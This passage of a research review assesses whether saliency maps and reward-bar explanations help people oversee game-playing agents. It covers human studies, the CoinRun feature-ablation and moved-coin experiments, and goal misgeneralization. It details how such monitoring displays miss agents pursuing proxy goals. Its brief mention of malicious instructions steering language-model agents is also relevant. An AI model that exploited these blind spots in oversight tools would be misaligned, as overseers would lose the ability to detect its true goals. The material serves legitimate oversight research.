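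Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model's predictions and image-based explanations than they were without AI. Predictions from systematically biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent the harm. The clinicians' medical knowledge evidently did not make the explanations an adequate safeguard.

Maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding maps was not statistically significant. All the surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice might account for some of the improvement.

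### What the favorable results have in common

People have sometimes found faults that nobody told them to look for. In a 2016 demonstration that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. People trusted it less after seeing explanations of its mistakes. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look at the model showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death.

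In both cases, viewers could name the feature and immediately see that it was a poor basis for the answer, because snow isn't part of a wolf and a priest's visit doesn't cause a death. The same was true of the backgrounds in the 2020 dog experiment. But the wolf study had no comparison group without explanations, so people might have lost some trust just from thinking about the mistakes for longer.

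The ImageNet result also depended on people being able to check labels against their own knowledge of everyday objects. To check an agent in the same way, an overseer would need to understand the game or job. Someone new to the game, for example, would have no reason to question a map that leaves the saw blank, because they wouldn't know that the saw is deadly.

Training is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied it separately. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people 12 examples with known results for each question. Kim and colleagues explained the method and showed one correct and one incorrect prediction, but people still accepted most wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues gave five practice questions with feedback, but the maps still weren't useful for judging dog breeds. Brief instruction is therefore not enough, but these studies can't show how much a longer course would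 help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests directing people's attention to a few relevant features and indicating how to use them. That could help with known faults, but trainers can't point out cues that nobody has thought of.

### What reviews of many experiments found

A 2025 systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, found that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results, while characteristics of the explanations had surprisingly little effect. This fits the individual experiments, in which people tended to do well when the model was right and badly when it was wrong.

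*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of classification experiments. People performed better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason for the improvement. The type of explanation seemed to matter very little, but a study's risk of bias was related to the size of its reported effect.

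A larger meta-analysis by Haag (2026) covers 4,589 participants and compares people who had AI support and explanations with people who had no help. That comparison can show whether AI support and explanations are useful together, but not how much the explanations contribute, because the AI's predictions alone might produce the gain. Average accuracy can also hide missed errors, as it did in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment.

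### From one decision to many

Some of these findings probably carry over to agents. People judged classifiers mainly by whether the labels looked right, and an overseer could judge an agent by its score in the same way. An agent that reaches every coin by always running to the right gets good results until someone moves the coin, much like the classifier that recognizes beagles by the canyons in the pictures. A map might highlight the wrong cue, but an overseer would still need to look at the right moment and realize that the cue was wrong.

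In the classifier experiments, people could judge each prediction from one picture, and the experimenters knew the correct label. Finding an error is harder in an agent because the mistake may come long before its consequences. Suppose the agent in the platform game jumps for a coin, lands on a ledge with no safe way off, and hits a buzzsaw two hundred frames later. The map at the moment of the jump shows the coin as good, and the map just before the collision shows the saw as bad. Both maps can be accurate, but neither marks the jump as a mistake. Tracing a language-model agent's harmful action back to a malicious instruction many steps earlier is hard for the same reason.

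Long sequences also produce more false alarms. In the bird study by Kim and colleagues, people rejected 32.8% of the wrong predictions and 27.6% of the correct ones. If an overseer had the same rates for an agent that made 100 decisions, one of them wrong, they would flag about 27 sound decisions and have about a one-in-three chance of flagging the wrong one. Nobody has measured these rates for agents with this method, and reviewing frames is a different task from identifying birds. An overseer who wrongly flagged only 5% of sound decisions would still raise about five false alarms in the same 100 decisions.

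Agents give an overseer more material to work with, because a spurious cue may appear repeatedly in one agent's behavior. People more readily doubted the dog classifier that relied on the background when the right kind of map kept highlighting the scenery. But consecutive game frames are nearly identical, so a thousand maps from one level may be little more useful than a single map. An overseer would learn more from a few maps of levels that differ in the feature they suspect.

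## Experiments on understanding and predicting agents

Experimenters have also tested how well people understand and predict agents, mostly small networks that played simple games. Saliency maps seldom helped people predict or describe what an agent did. Bar charts of the rewards an agent expected, and clips of well-chosen moments in its play, helped more. Only one of the main experiments clearly used a signed saliency display, and that experiment did not compare it with an unsigned version.

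### Predicting the next move

That experiment is the 2018 Ms. Pacman study by Iyer and colleagues. Their object saliency maps used shading to show both positive and negative saliency in a single panel.

One task tested whether people could match the maps to the game. Forty participants watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three frames of maps and judged whether these came from the clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from a different clip, in which Ms. Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

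In the prediction task, the 1.5-point advantage of maps over screenshots was not statistically significant, but each group had only 20 people. If the ranges reported with the group averages are standard deviations, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 9, which rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one.

Results also varied between clips, which the averages don't show. The maps helped in the ninth clip, the one with the cherry, and people's explanations suggest how. All but one of the explanations from the screenshot group mentioned the cherry, while people with maps circled the dark shapes below Ms. Pacman. People with maps also did better on the third clip, but the screenshot group did better on the second. An overseer who doesn't yet know what the agent will do can't tell whether maps or screenshots would work better.

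The comparison also put the maps at a disadvantage because they replaced the screenshots instead of accompanying them. Viewers saw shaded shapes that were hard to identify, and they could not see the walls of the maze. They had watched the clip beforehand, which would have helped, but they still had to remember which shape was a ghost and which was a pellet. Keeping the original frame beside the maps, as the CoinRun interface does, avoids this problem.

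Iyer and colleagues suggest that people might have done better with a clearer tutorial and longer training, since they had only two practice trials per task and took the test as a group, watching a projector. Their improvement during the matching task gives this some support. However, learning to match maps to clips is easier than learning to predict an agent, and nobody repeated the prediction task with better-trained viewers.

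In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well people could predict an agent's actions. They built a small strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chooses which of four quadrants of the map to attack. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. In two-hour sessions, 124 people with no background in AI went through 14 of the agent's decisions. They predicted each attack before seeing what the agent did and any explanation of it, so the explanation could not reveal the answer. Depending on their group, they saw unsigned saliency maps, signed reward bars (which show how many points of each kind the agent expects), both, or neither.

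To predict better, people therefore had to apply what earlier explanations had taught them. No group showed any sign of improving over the session, and the best kind of help varied from one decision to the next:

- On four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so there was little left to explain.
- On three others, people without explanations did best and people with both kinds did worst. Someone without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both kinds tried to account for everything they had seen.
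- On two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.
- On one decision where the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of defending an ally, 77% of people were wrong. Of the few who were right, 68% had seen reward bars.

People with both kinds of explanation also needed more time. At every decision, their extra time was more than the extra time for maps plus the extra time for bars. They hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one, which would spare them extra work on easy decisions. But people would have to recognize the hard decisions, and most of those who wrongly expected the agent to defend its ally probably saw no reason to ask.

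### Reward bars and descriptions of the agent

Reward bars did more to help people describe how the agent worked. To produce them, the designer divides the reward into types, such as "enemy damaged" and "ally damaged", and trains the agent to estimate each type separately. The action value is the sum of these estimates:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the future reward of type $c$ that the agent expects if it takes action $a$. Each estimate becomes a bar above or below zero.

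Suppose the platform game awarded points for coins and deducted them for saws. For "jump", the agent might predict +6 from coins and −2 from saws, a total of 4. For "wait", it might predict +3 and −0.5, a total of 2.5. The bars would show that the agent scores jumping higher even though it predicts losing more points to saws. The minus sign is easier to interpret than one on a saliency map because it means a predicted loss of points rather than a reduction relative to some baseline image. However, the bars don't show which saw on the screen the agent is responding to.

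After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked all participants to describe the agent's method and scored the answers against a list of correct ideas. Only the group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, people who had seen bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.01). The advantage for maps was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

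The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random, which occasionally hurt its own allies, and its estimates came to include those losses. The random attacks stopped after training, but the estimates did not change. The agent therefore predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy and would later harm an ally only if it had no other option. The researchers called this "paranoia". Eight people noticed it, all of whom had seen reward bars.

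If about half of the participants saw the bars, and the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight people who noticed the fault would be in that half is about 1 in 256. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the researchers singled out this idea from 18 they had tracked. Only about one in eight of the roughly 62 people who saw the bars noticed the fault, even though it was displayed throughout the session, so the result is less encouraging for oversight than it sounds.

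Saliency maps also seemed to help people notice that the agent changed its behavior when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps. But a split at least that favorable to the maps would happen by chance about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

This experiment doesn't establish that signed displays work better than unsigned ones. Unlike the maps, the bars had signs, but they also named the type of reward, put each estimate on a scale, and covered every available action. Any of these differences could explain the bars' advantage. To isolate the effect of the signs, the researchers would have had to show another group the same bars with every value drawn upward, or add signs to the maps.

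Later results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the named rewards. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities in a driving game and in Ms. Pacman. They asked people which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, the driving study had 127 participants and the Ms. Pacman study had 159. Bars improved accuracy in both games, more clearly in Ms. Pacman (p < 0.001).

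In the driving game, the bars covered three rewards, all positive. People could succeed just by comparing the bars' heights, so the sign can't explain why the bars helped. One agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars were right about its priorities 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the moments to show, compared with 18% or 26% for people who saw videos without bars.

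Septon and colleagues admit that the bars may have suited their question too well. When people are asked which reward an agent values more, a chart of expected rewards comes close to giving them the answer. People with bars also saw still images while the others saw videos, so the comparison changed two things. Bars also require an agent trained with separate rewards, so an overseer can't simply add them to an existing agent. Training this way needn't make the agent perform worse, since in the driving game such an agent earned about as much reward as an ordinary one.

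A minus sign can be very informative when it fits only one account of the agent's behavior. In the 2025 goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, one kind of explanation forecast the agent's rewards over the next 40 time steps. Only the agent that was trying to lose its life received negative rewards, so a negative forecast was enough to identify its goal. People identified that goal only 50.5% of the time, though this was higher than the average of about 30% for the other three goals. Because the sign belonged to a reward forecast rather than an attribution, the result doesn't show that people can use the sign of an attribution.

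### Choosing the moments to show

An explanation of a single decision depends on which decision the designer picks. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of this choice and of adding saliency maps. The study used three trained Ms. Pacman agents: one with the normal score as its reward, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with a large extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each of 134 people saw five short clips per agent. Some people saw clips from random moments, while others saw a varied set of moments, picked by software, when the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second-best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps in green over the video.

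People selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, and then judged which of two agents would play better. In this table, a higher object score is better:

| Clips | Object score | Better agent identified |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected, with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Selecting the clips significantly raised the object score, with or without maps. It also helped people without maps identify the better agent. Adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. With random clips, the object score was lower with maps, but the researchers tested only for improvements, so they didn't report whether this drop was significant.

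People who saw selected clips with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better than people who saw selected clips alone (2.13 points versus 1.50, p = 0.09). They also noticed more often that the agents relied mainly on the area around Ms. Pacman. The evidence here is about as strong as the evidence for maps in the strategy game. Two borderline results in the same direction make a small benefit plausible, though neither is convincing by itself.

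Many people apparently didn't use the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, some people wrongly thought an agent was good because its highlights were spread across the screen, which they took to mean it was considering more information. The highlights were spread out because the agent hadn't yet learned what was important. One participant in the main study wondered whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area.

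The maps had weaknesses that a better display might avoid. They were hard to follow because they changed while the video played. The researchers also found in their own checks that the maps depended little on which action they were meant to explain. The maps showed only positive evidence, so they could not show that a ghost counted against a move, even for the agent trained with the extra penalty. The experiment is therefore better evidence against adding this particular map to a video than against signed displays.

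Seeing more of the agent's behavior also worked best in the study by Towers and colleagues. People identified the agent's goal 53.0% of the time when they watched a video of it in a similar situation during training. They were right 34.9% of the time with the reward forecast and 28.7% with a written description of the next action. Saliency maps had the lowest accuracy. An agent's goal becomes clear over many moves, so a video has an obvious advantage over a picture of one decision. For an overseer with limited time, choosing informative episodes may help more than adding saliency colors to ordinary ones.

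### Recognizing a planted fault

Results with saliency maps were more encouraging when an agent relied on something plainly irrelevant. Greydanus and colleagues trained two agents to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and added a row of dots to the top of the screen. For one agent, the dots encoded an expert's move, which it could copy. The other agent saw random dots, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both agents played well, and even the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching.

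They then asked 31 students which agent had the more robust strategy, first after ordinary videos and again after the same videos with unsigned saliency maps. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that learned from the game | 11 | 18 |
| The agent that copied the dots | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With maps, 21 of the 31 students also identified the dots as the main information used by the agent that copied them. Without maps, 21 had named the ball. The agent's behavior alone couldn't have shown them that it used the dots, so this is a real use for a saliency map.

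But no separate group watched the ordinary videos twice. Some students may have changed their minds because they had more time to think, or because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. Relying on the dots was also an unusually easy fault to recognize, like the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, because the dots had no role in the game and stood apart from everything that did. Even so, 13 of the 31 students failed to choose the sounder agent. A fault that involved a normal part of the game, such as relying on a wall that happens to stand beside every coin, would be harder to spot.

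### Solving a puzzle compared with identifying a goal

The largest benefit from a saliency map in these experiments comes from chess. Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players of roughly club strength. Some puzzles came without a map. Others came with a map that explained the move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish, made with one of three methods:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
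|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| Method of Puri and colleagues | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

The method of Puri and colleagues, which concentrates on pieces that matter specifically to the chosen move, raised the success rate by almost 16 percentage points. The other two maps apparently made players worse than having no map at all, although the paper's text describes the map by Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own figures. The researchers suggest that the map by Greydanus and colleagues confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They report no significance tests, so the exact differences should be treated with some caution, but a fall from 57% to 25% is a serious reason to be careful about which map people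 are shown.

This experiment tested how well players could find the best move, not how well they could oversee an agent. The map explained a move that Stockfish had already found, so a good map gave players a hint by highlighting the pieces involved in the solution. Players could use the hint without learning anything about how Stockfish works, much as people in the hotel-review experiments could benefit from the colors without understanding the classifier.

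Towers and colleagues tested saliency maps made with the same method that had worked so well in chess. Using these maps, 100 participants each answered four questions about the goals of Ms. Pacman agents. If they had all guessed, about 68 would have been right at least once and about 5 would have been right three or four times. The actual numbers were 67 and 5. The method's success in chess was therefore a poor guide to its usefulness for identifying goals.

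### Recent work and the missing experiment

Agents have changed a lot since most of these experiments, but the way researchers evaluate saliency maps has changed less. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret the pictures themselves. Zuo and colleagues did ask other people about the maps, but they only asked whether the maps helped.

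Work on robots suggests a more demanding test. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) uses attributions over both camera images and written instructions to diagnose a navigation model's mistakes. In one case, the model turned toward a stove it was supposed to pass. The attributions were stronger for "stove" than for "passing by", which the researchers plausibly interpret as the model giving too little weight to the action phrase. An experimenter could show overseers the same attributions without this interpretation, ask them what went wrong, and then reword the instruction to test their answers.

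Replacing the human overseers with AI models would not settle whether signed saliency displays help people. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) originally aimed to test whether a robot policy's generated video of the future helps to identify an approaching error. The researchers had planned to use human annotators but replaced them with two vision-language models, which interpret images and text. The models' labels showed no measurable benefit from the videos, but the labels were too unreliable to establish whether the videos contained useful information. Even with reliable labels, the result would have applied to those two models and not necessarily to people.

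Two other recent experiments tested explanations on people, but neither used an attribution display. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, to test whether explanations help people recognize why an agent failed. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how several agents coordinate their tasks. People answered questions about coordination better with the paper's new summaries than with a simpler version.

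A limited search found no controlled human study of a split view for game, robot or language-model agents. None of the experiments described here showed people the same attributions with and without signs. How accurately people read the CoinRun panels is therefore unknown, apart from what the developers learned by using the panels themselves.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. All groups would see the same frames from the same agents and would differ only in whether they saw an unsigned map, a combined signed map, a split view or no map. Participants would answer questions about the agent's next move, its goal and any fault, and the experimenters would know the correct answers from how they had trained the agent. The experiment would need many more people than the 2018 study. If scores varied as much as they did in the prediction task by Iyer and colleagues, each group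 would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two displays.

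## Audit conclusions tested by changing the game

Researchers have checked some of the conclusions that the CoinRun panels suggest with intervention tests, in which they change the model or its environment and see whether behavior changes as an explanation predicts. In 2020 the developers edited their network, and another team later moved the coin. The panels were a good guide to which objects the network detects but a poor guide to what the agent is trying to do.

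### What the developers found

The developers trained their network for about two billion time steps. It receives one small image at a time and has no memory, so it can use only the current frame. Software lays out each level at random but always puts the coin, the only source of reward, at the end.

The trained agent failed about one level in 200. The developers stepped through a few failures frame by frame and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the saw came back into view too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The explanations are plausible, but the developers call these examples cherry-picked. Replaying the first scene without the enemy would have tested whether the blocked view of the saw caused the collision.

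They also looked for errors in the network's estimates by searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. They found two cases that they call hallucinations. In one, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The panels showed that the jump came from a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which the network treated as a coin. In the other, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. The frame contained a real buzzsaw, but the largest buzzsaw patch covered the agent, which was gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behavior.

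This is a good use of a signed display. The panels suggested a cause for the sudden drop that an auditor could check, which the numbers alone would not have done. The agent comes in several colors, so the auditor could repaint it beige and see whether the estimate returns to about 94%. However, these frames came from a search for surprising moments. Someone watching ordinary play with the panels open could easily have missed an error that lasted one time step.

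The developers tentatively blamed the unexpected signs on correlated features, and also warned that attributions were strange in unusual frames. When the network treated the agent as a buzzsaw, most types of object had large positive and negative attributions at once, and some of the attribution fell outside the types labelled in the interface. The developers had no good explanation for this. It is a serious limitation because unusual frames are often the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

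Even experts disagreed about what the displays showed. Two of the researchers independently scored features from networks trained on different numbers of levels, without being told the numbers. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its attributions made sense. For one network trained on 100 levels, their average scores were 52.5% and 8.75%. Scores were higher for networks trained on 100,000 levels (70% to 96%), though the developers describe the process as subjective and noisy. Asking whether an attribution "makes sense" also favors maps that match the viewer's idea of good play, which can mislead if the agent has learned something else.

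### Removing a feature from the network

The developers then tested whether the features they had named affected the agent's behavior. In the hidden layer, each type of object corresponds roughly to a direction among the activations. If $v$ is the buzzsaw direction and $h$ is the list of activations at one position, the edit replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

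This removes the part of $h$ that points along $v$ and keeps the rest. The developers built the change into the weights of the next layer, so no retraining was necessary. They made one network "blind" to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels that the agent failed, by what it hit:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
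|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and hardly changed how often other failures occurred. This is strong evidence that the feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws. The enemy edit was somewhat less precise, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

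But the buzzsaw edit produced only about 39% of the increase that invisible buzzsaws did:

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 0.39.$$

Repeating the edit didn't raise this above about half without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface had not identified. An overseer who saw no buzzsaw patch on a frame couldn't safely conclude that the agent had failed to detect the saw.

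The edit also didn't test whether the sign was right. The value function and the policy share the edited layer, but the failure rates measure only what the policy does, so the agent would have hit just as many saws if the panels had shown saws as raising the value estimate. To test the sign, the developers could have deleted saws from many frames and checked whether the value estimate rose.

### Moving the coin

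Coins usually appear in the "good news" panel, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent is trying to reach the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, in the 100,000 training levels, but in the test levels it was in a random place the agent could reach.

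The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They also ran the network that the developers of the CoinRun panels published, and that network ignored the coin too unless it happened to run into it.

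"Ignored" may be slightly too strong. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often than that. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels, where a standard agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, so the agent's rate doesn't show that it often went for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done better only because it survived better. In one of their levels, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

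The fault was easy to reduce once the researchers knew about it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. But a developer could not have learned from the "good news" panel that those levels were needed.

### From good news to a goal

A coin can raise the value estimate in one frame without being the agent's goal. Inferring the goal from the value estimate can fail because the levels change, because the policy doesn't follow the value function, or because the agent uses an object without pursuing it.

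On the training levels, the coin is always near the end, so a saliency map can't show how the network would respond to a coin somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin, and compared their critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had apparently learned to respond to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

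To test whether the policy followed the critic, the researchers built levels where the agent could walk through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall. The agent kept running to the right all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back after passing through. The true rate of stopping is therefore unlikely to be above about 3%. The critic's goal was roughly "get to the wall", while the policy's was "move right", so even a perfect map of the critic would have led a viewer to the wrong prediction.

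Finally, an agent can rely on an object without pursuing it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that played the tennis-like game Pong and easily beat its computer opponent. Saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was aiming the ball past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer return the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that the opponent moves up and down with the ball, so the agent had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The map correctly marked the paddle as important, but viewers had guessed the wrong reason.

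Langosco and colleagues also made signed maps of their critic, with blue for positive influence and red for negative. They found the signs hard to understand, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to be positive, so they interpreted only the strength of the influence. In the maps, the end wall seemed to influence the critic more than the coin did. The maps couldn't rule out that the coin also had an influence, so the comparison of 950 images was needed to address that.

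### The developers' reply

The team that moved the coin also applied the developers' own tools to the new levels. The coin generally no longer had a positive attribution, and no single feature seemed to detect coins wherever they appeared. One of the developers agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several technical problems with this use of the maps:

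- The published network had learned on the original version of CoinRun, which paints the agent's speed into a corner of each frame. The levels with moved coins came from a later version without this, so they were unfamiliar in two ways.
- The team used the new levels both to choose which features to display and to calculate their attributions. The original coin feature might still have had some influence but not enough to be selected.
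- A weaker coin attribution could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might give the coin feature less weight.
- The sample images that illustrate a feature are the ones that activate it most. One feature's samples all contained buzzsaws, although it often marked platforms with no buzzsaw.

The first problem could also have affected how the published network behaved on the new levels, but it can't explain the main result, because Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on the later version. The reply weakens the evidence from the maps more than the evidence from the agents' behavior.

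The third point matters for repairing an agent. If the early layers recognize coins only when they are next to a wall, the agent needs to see coins in more places, but if they recognize coins everywhere and the value function gives them no weight, better detection won't help. An auditor could tell these cases apart by keeping the original coin feature and measuring its activation and attribution as the coin moves. The last point applies to legends, since a label based on a few extreme examples can make a feature look more specific than it is.

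### Claims based on Atari maps

The CoinRun developers did more to check their conclusions than most researchers of the time. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about game-playing agents. All 46 claims in these papers relied on the assumption that bright areas showed what the agent was focusing on. Of these, 40 also explained the agent's behavior, and only 3 were supported by further experimental evidence.

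In two of those three cases, the researchers changed the game. One map suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorized its route, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent left it uneaten. A Space Invaders agent seemed to have a fixed habit of shooting from the left. When the researchers inverted the enemies' triangular formation, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. Both tests supported the original claims, but so few claims were tested that nobody knew whether most of them were true or false.

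Greydanus and colleagues noticed that just before their Pong agent hit a winning shot, the saliency map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed routine that worked against one predictable opponent. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested this idea. Other claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

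Atrey and colleagues recommend specifying in every claim which objects are bright, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behavior results. They then tested three such claims on agents they trained themselves. They changed the state of the game and had it draw the new frame, rather than blurring or repainting the image.

Breakout players can score heavily by opening a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. Saliency maps are often bright at the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim for it. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move. Atrey and colleagues found that the patch faded when they shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. It also didn't persist when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which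 is evidence against a general rule of aiming at tunnels. But the researchers measured the map's brightness, not where the ball went, so the agent might still aim at a tunnel in the usual place, or even at one that had moved. Counting how often the ball enters a moved tunnel would be a more direct test.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. The researchers suspected that the agent was using the score to keep track of its route. They changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes lowered the reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but it gave little indication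 of how much harm a change would do. The result also doesn't show that the score guided the agent's route, because unfamiliar numbers could have disrupted the agent in some other way.

The paper's statistics for this test need correcting. With object saliency maps, the four correlations between change in reward and change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The text says that only one was statistically significant, but the paper's table shows that three were. The calculation also seems to treat about 1,000 consecutive time steps as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The main conclusion still holds, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

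In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter, suggesting that the agent had learned to identify nearby threats. The researchers compared distance with brightness in 1,000 frames and then moved enemies nearer to the player or farther away. With object saliency, neither test showed a consistent relationship. The paper reports the same for blur-based maps, but its appendix shows that all five enemies tended to be brighter when they were closer, with modest correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Moving the enemies had a clear effect on the brightness of only one of the five, and that effect was weak. Viewers of those maps would therefore have noticed a real pattern, but distance apparently didn't cause it. This test again measured brightness, so it doesn't show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies.

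Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but not for confirming them. The Amidar score supports both points, since the map pointed to a real dependence but only an experiment could establish it. None of their three claims involved a sign. A signed map would add a claim about the direction of each effect, which would also need testing.

Later researchers have partly followed this advice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the attributions for each object over a fixed set of images, so any change during training must come from the network and not the images. It compares agents that differ in one known respect, such as their reward, and checks whether they also behave differently. This is slower than looking at a few striking frames, but it gives viewers much less room to invent an explanation.

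### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that fails after a change to its game may have the wrong goal, or it may be unable to cope with the change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, it followed the guide skillfully and kept losing points. It had learned the wrong goal of following its partner, which had always been a good way to earn points in training.

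By this standard, the CoinRun evidence is better than the Pong evidence. The CoinRun agents still ran, jumped and dodged well after the coin moved, so they had the skills they needed. The Pong agent couldn't return the ball once its opponent disappeared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* warns that such a drop in performance may only show that an agent adapts badly.

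Researchers can check whether an agent fails because it lacks skill or because it is pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the wrong goal they are suspected of pursuing, which was never part of their training reward. It then tests them on levels where the right and wrong goals call for the same behavior. An agent that does well on the wrong goal and on these levels, but poorly on the intended goal elsewhere, has the skill and is using it for something else. For CoinRun, this would mean counting how often the agent reaches the end of the level as well as how often it gets the coin.

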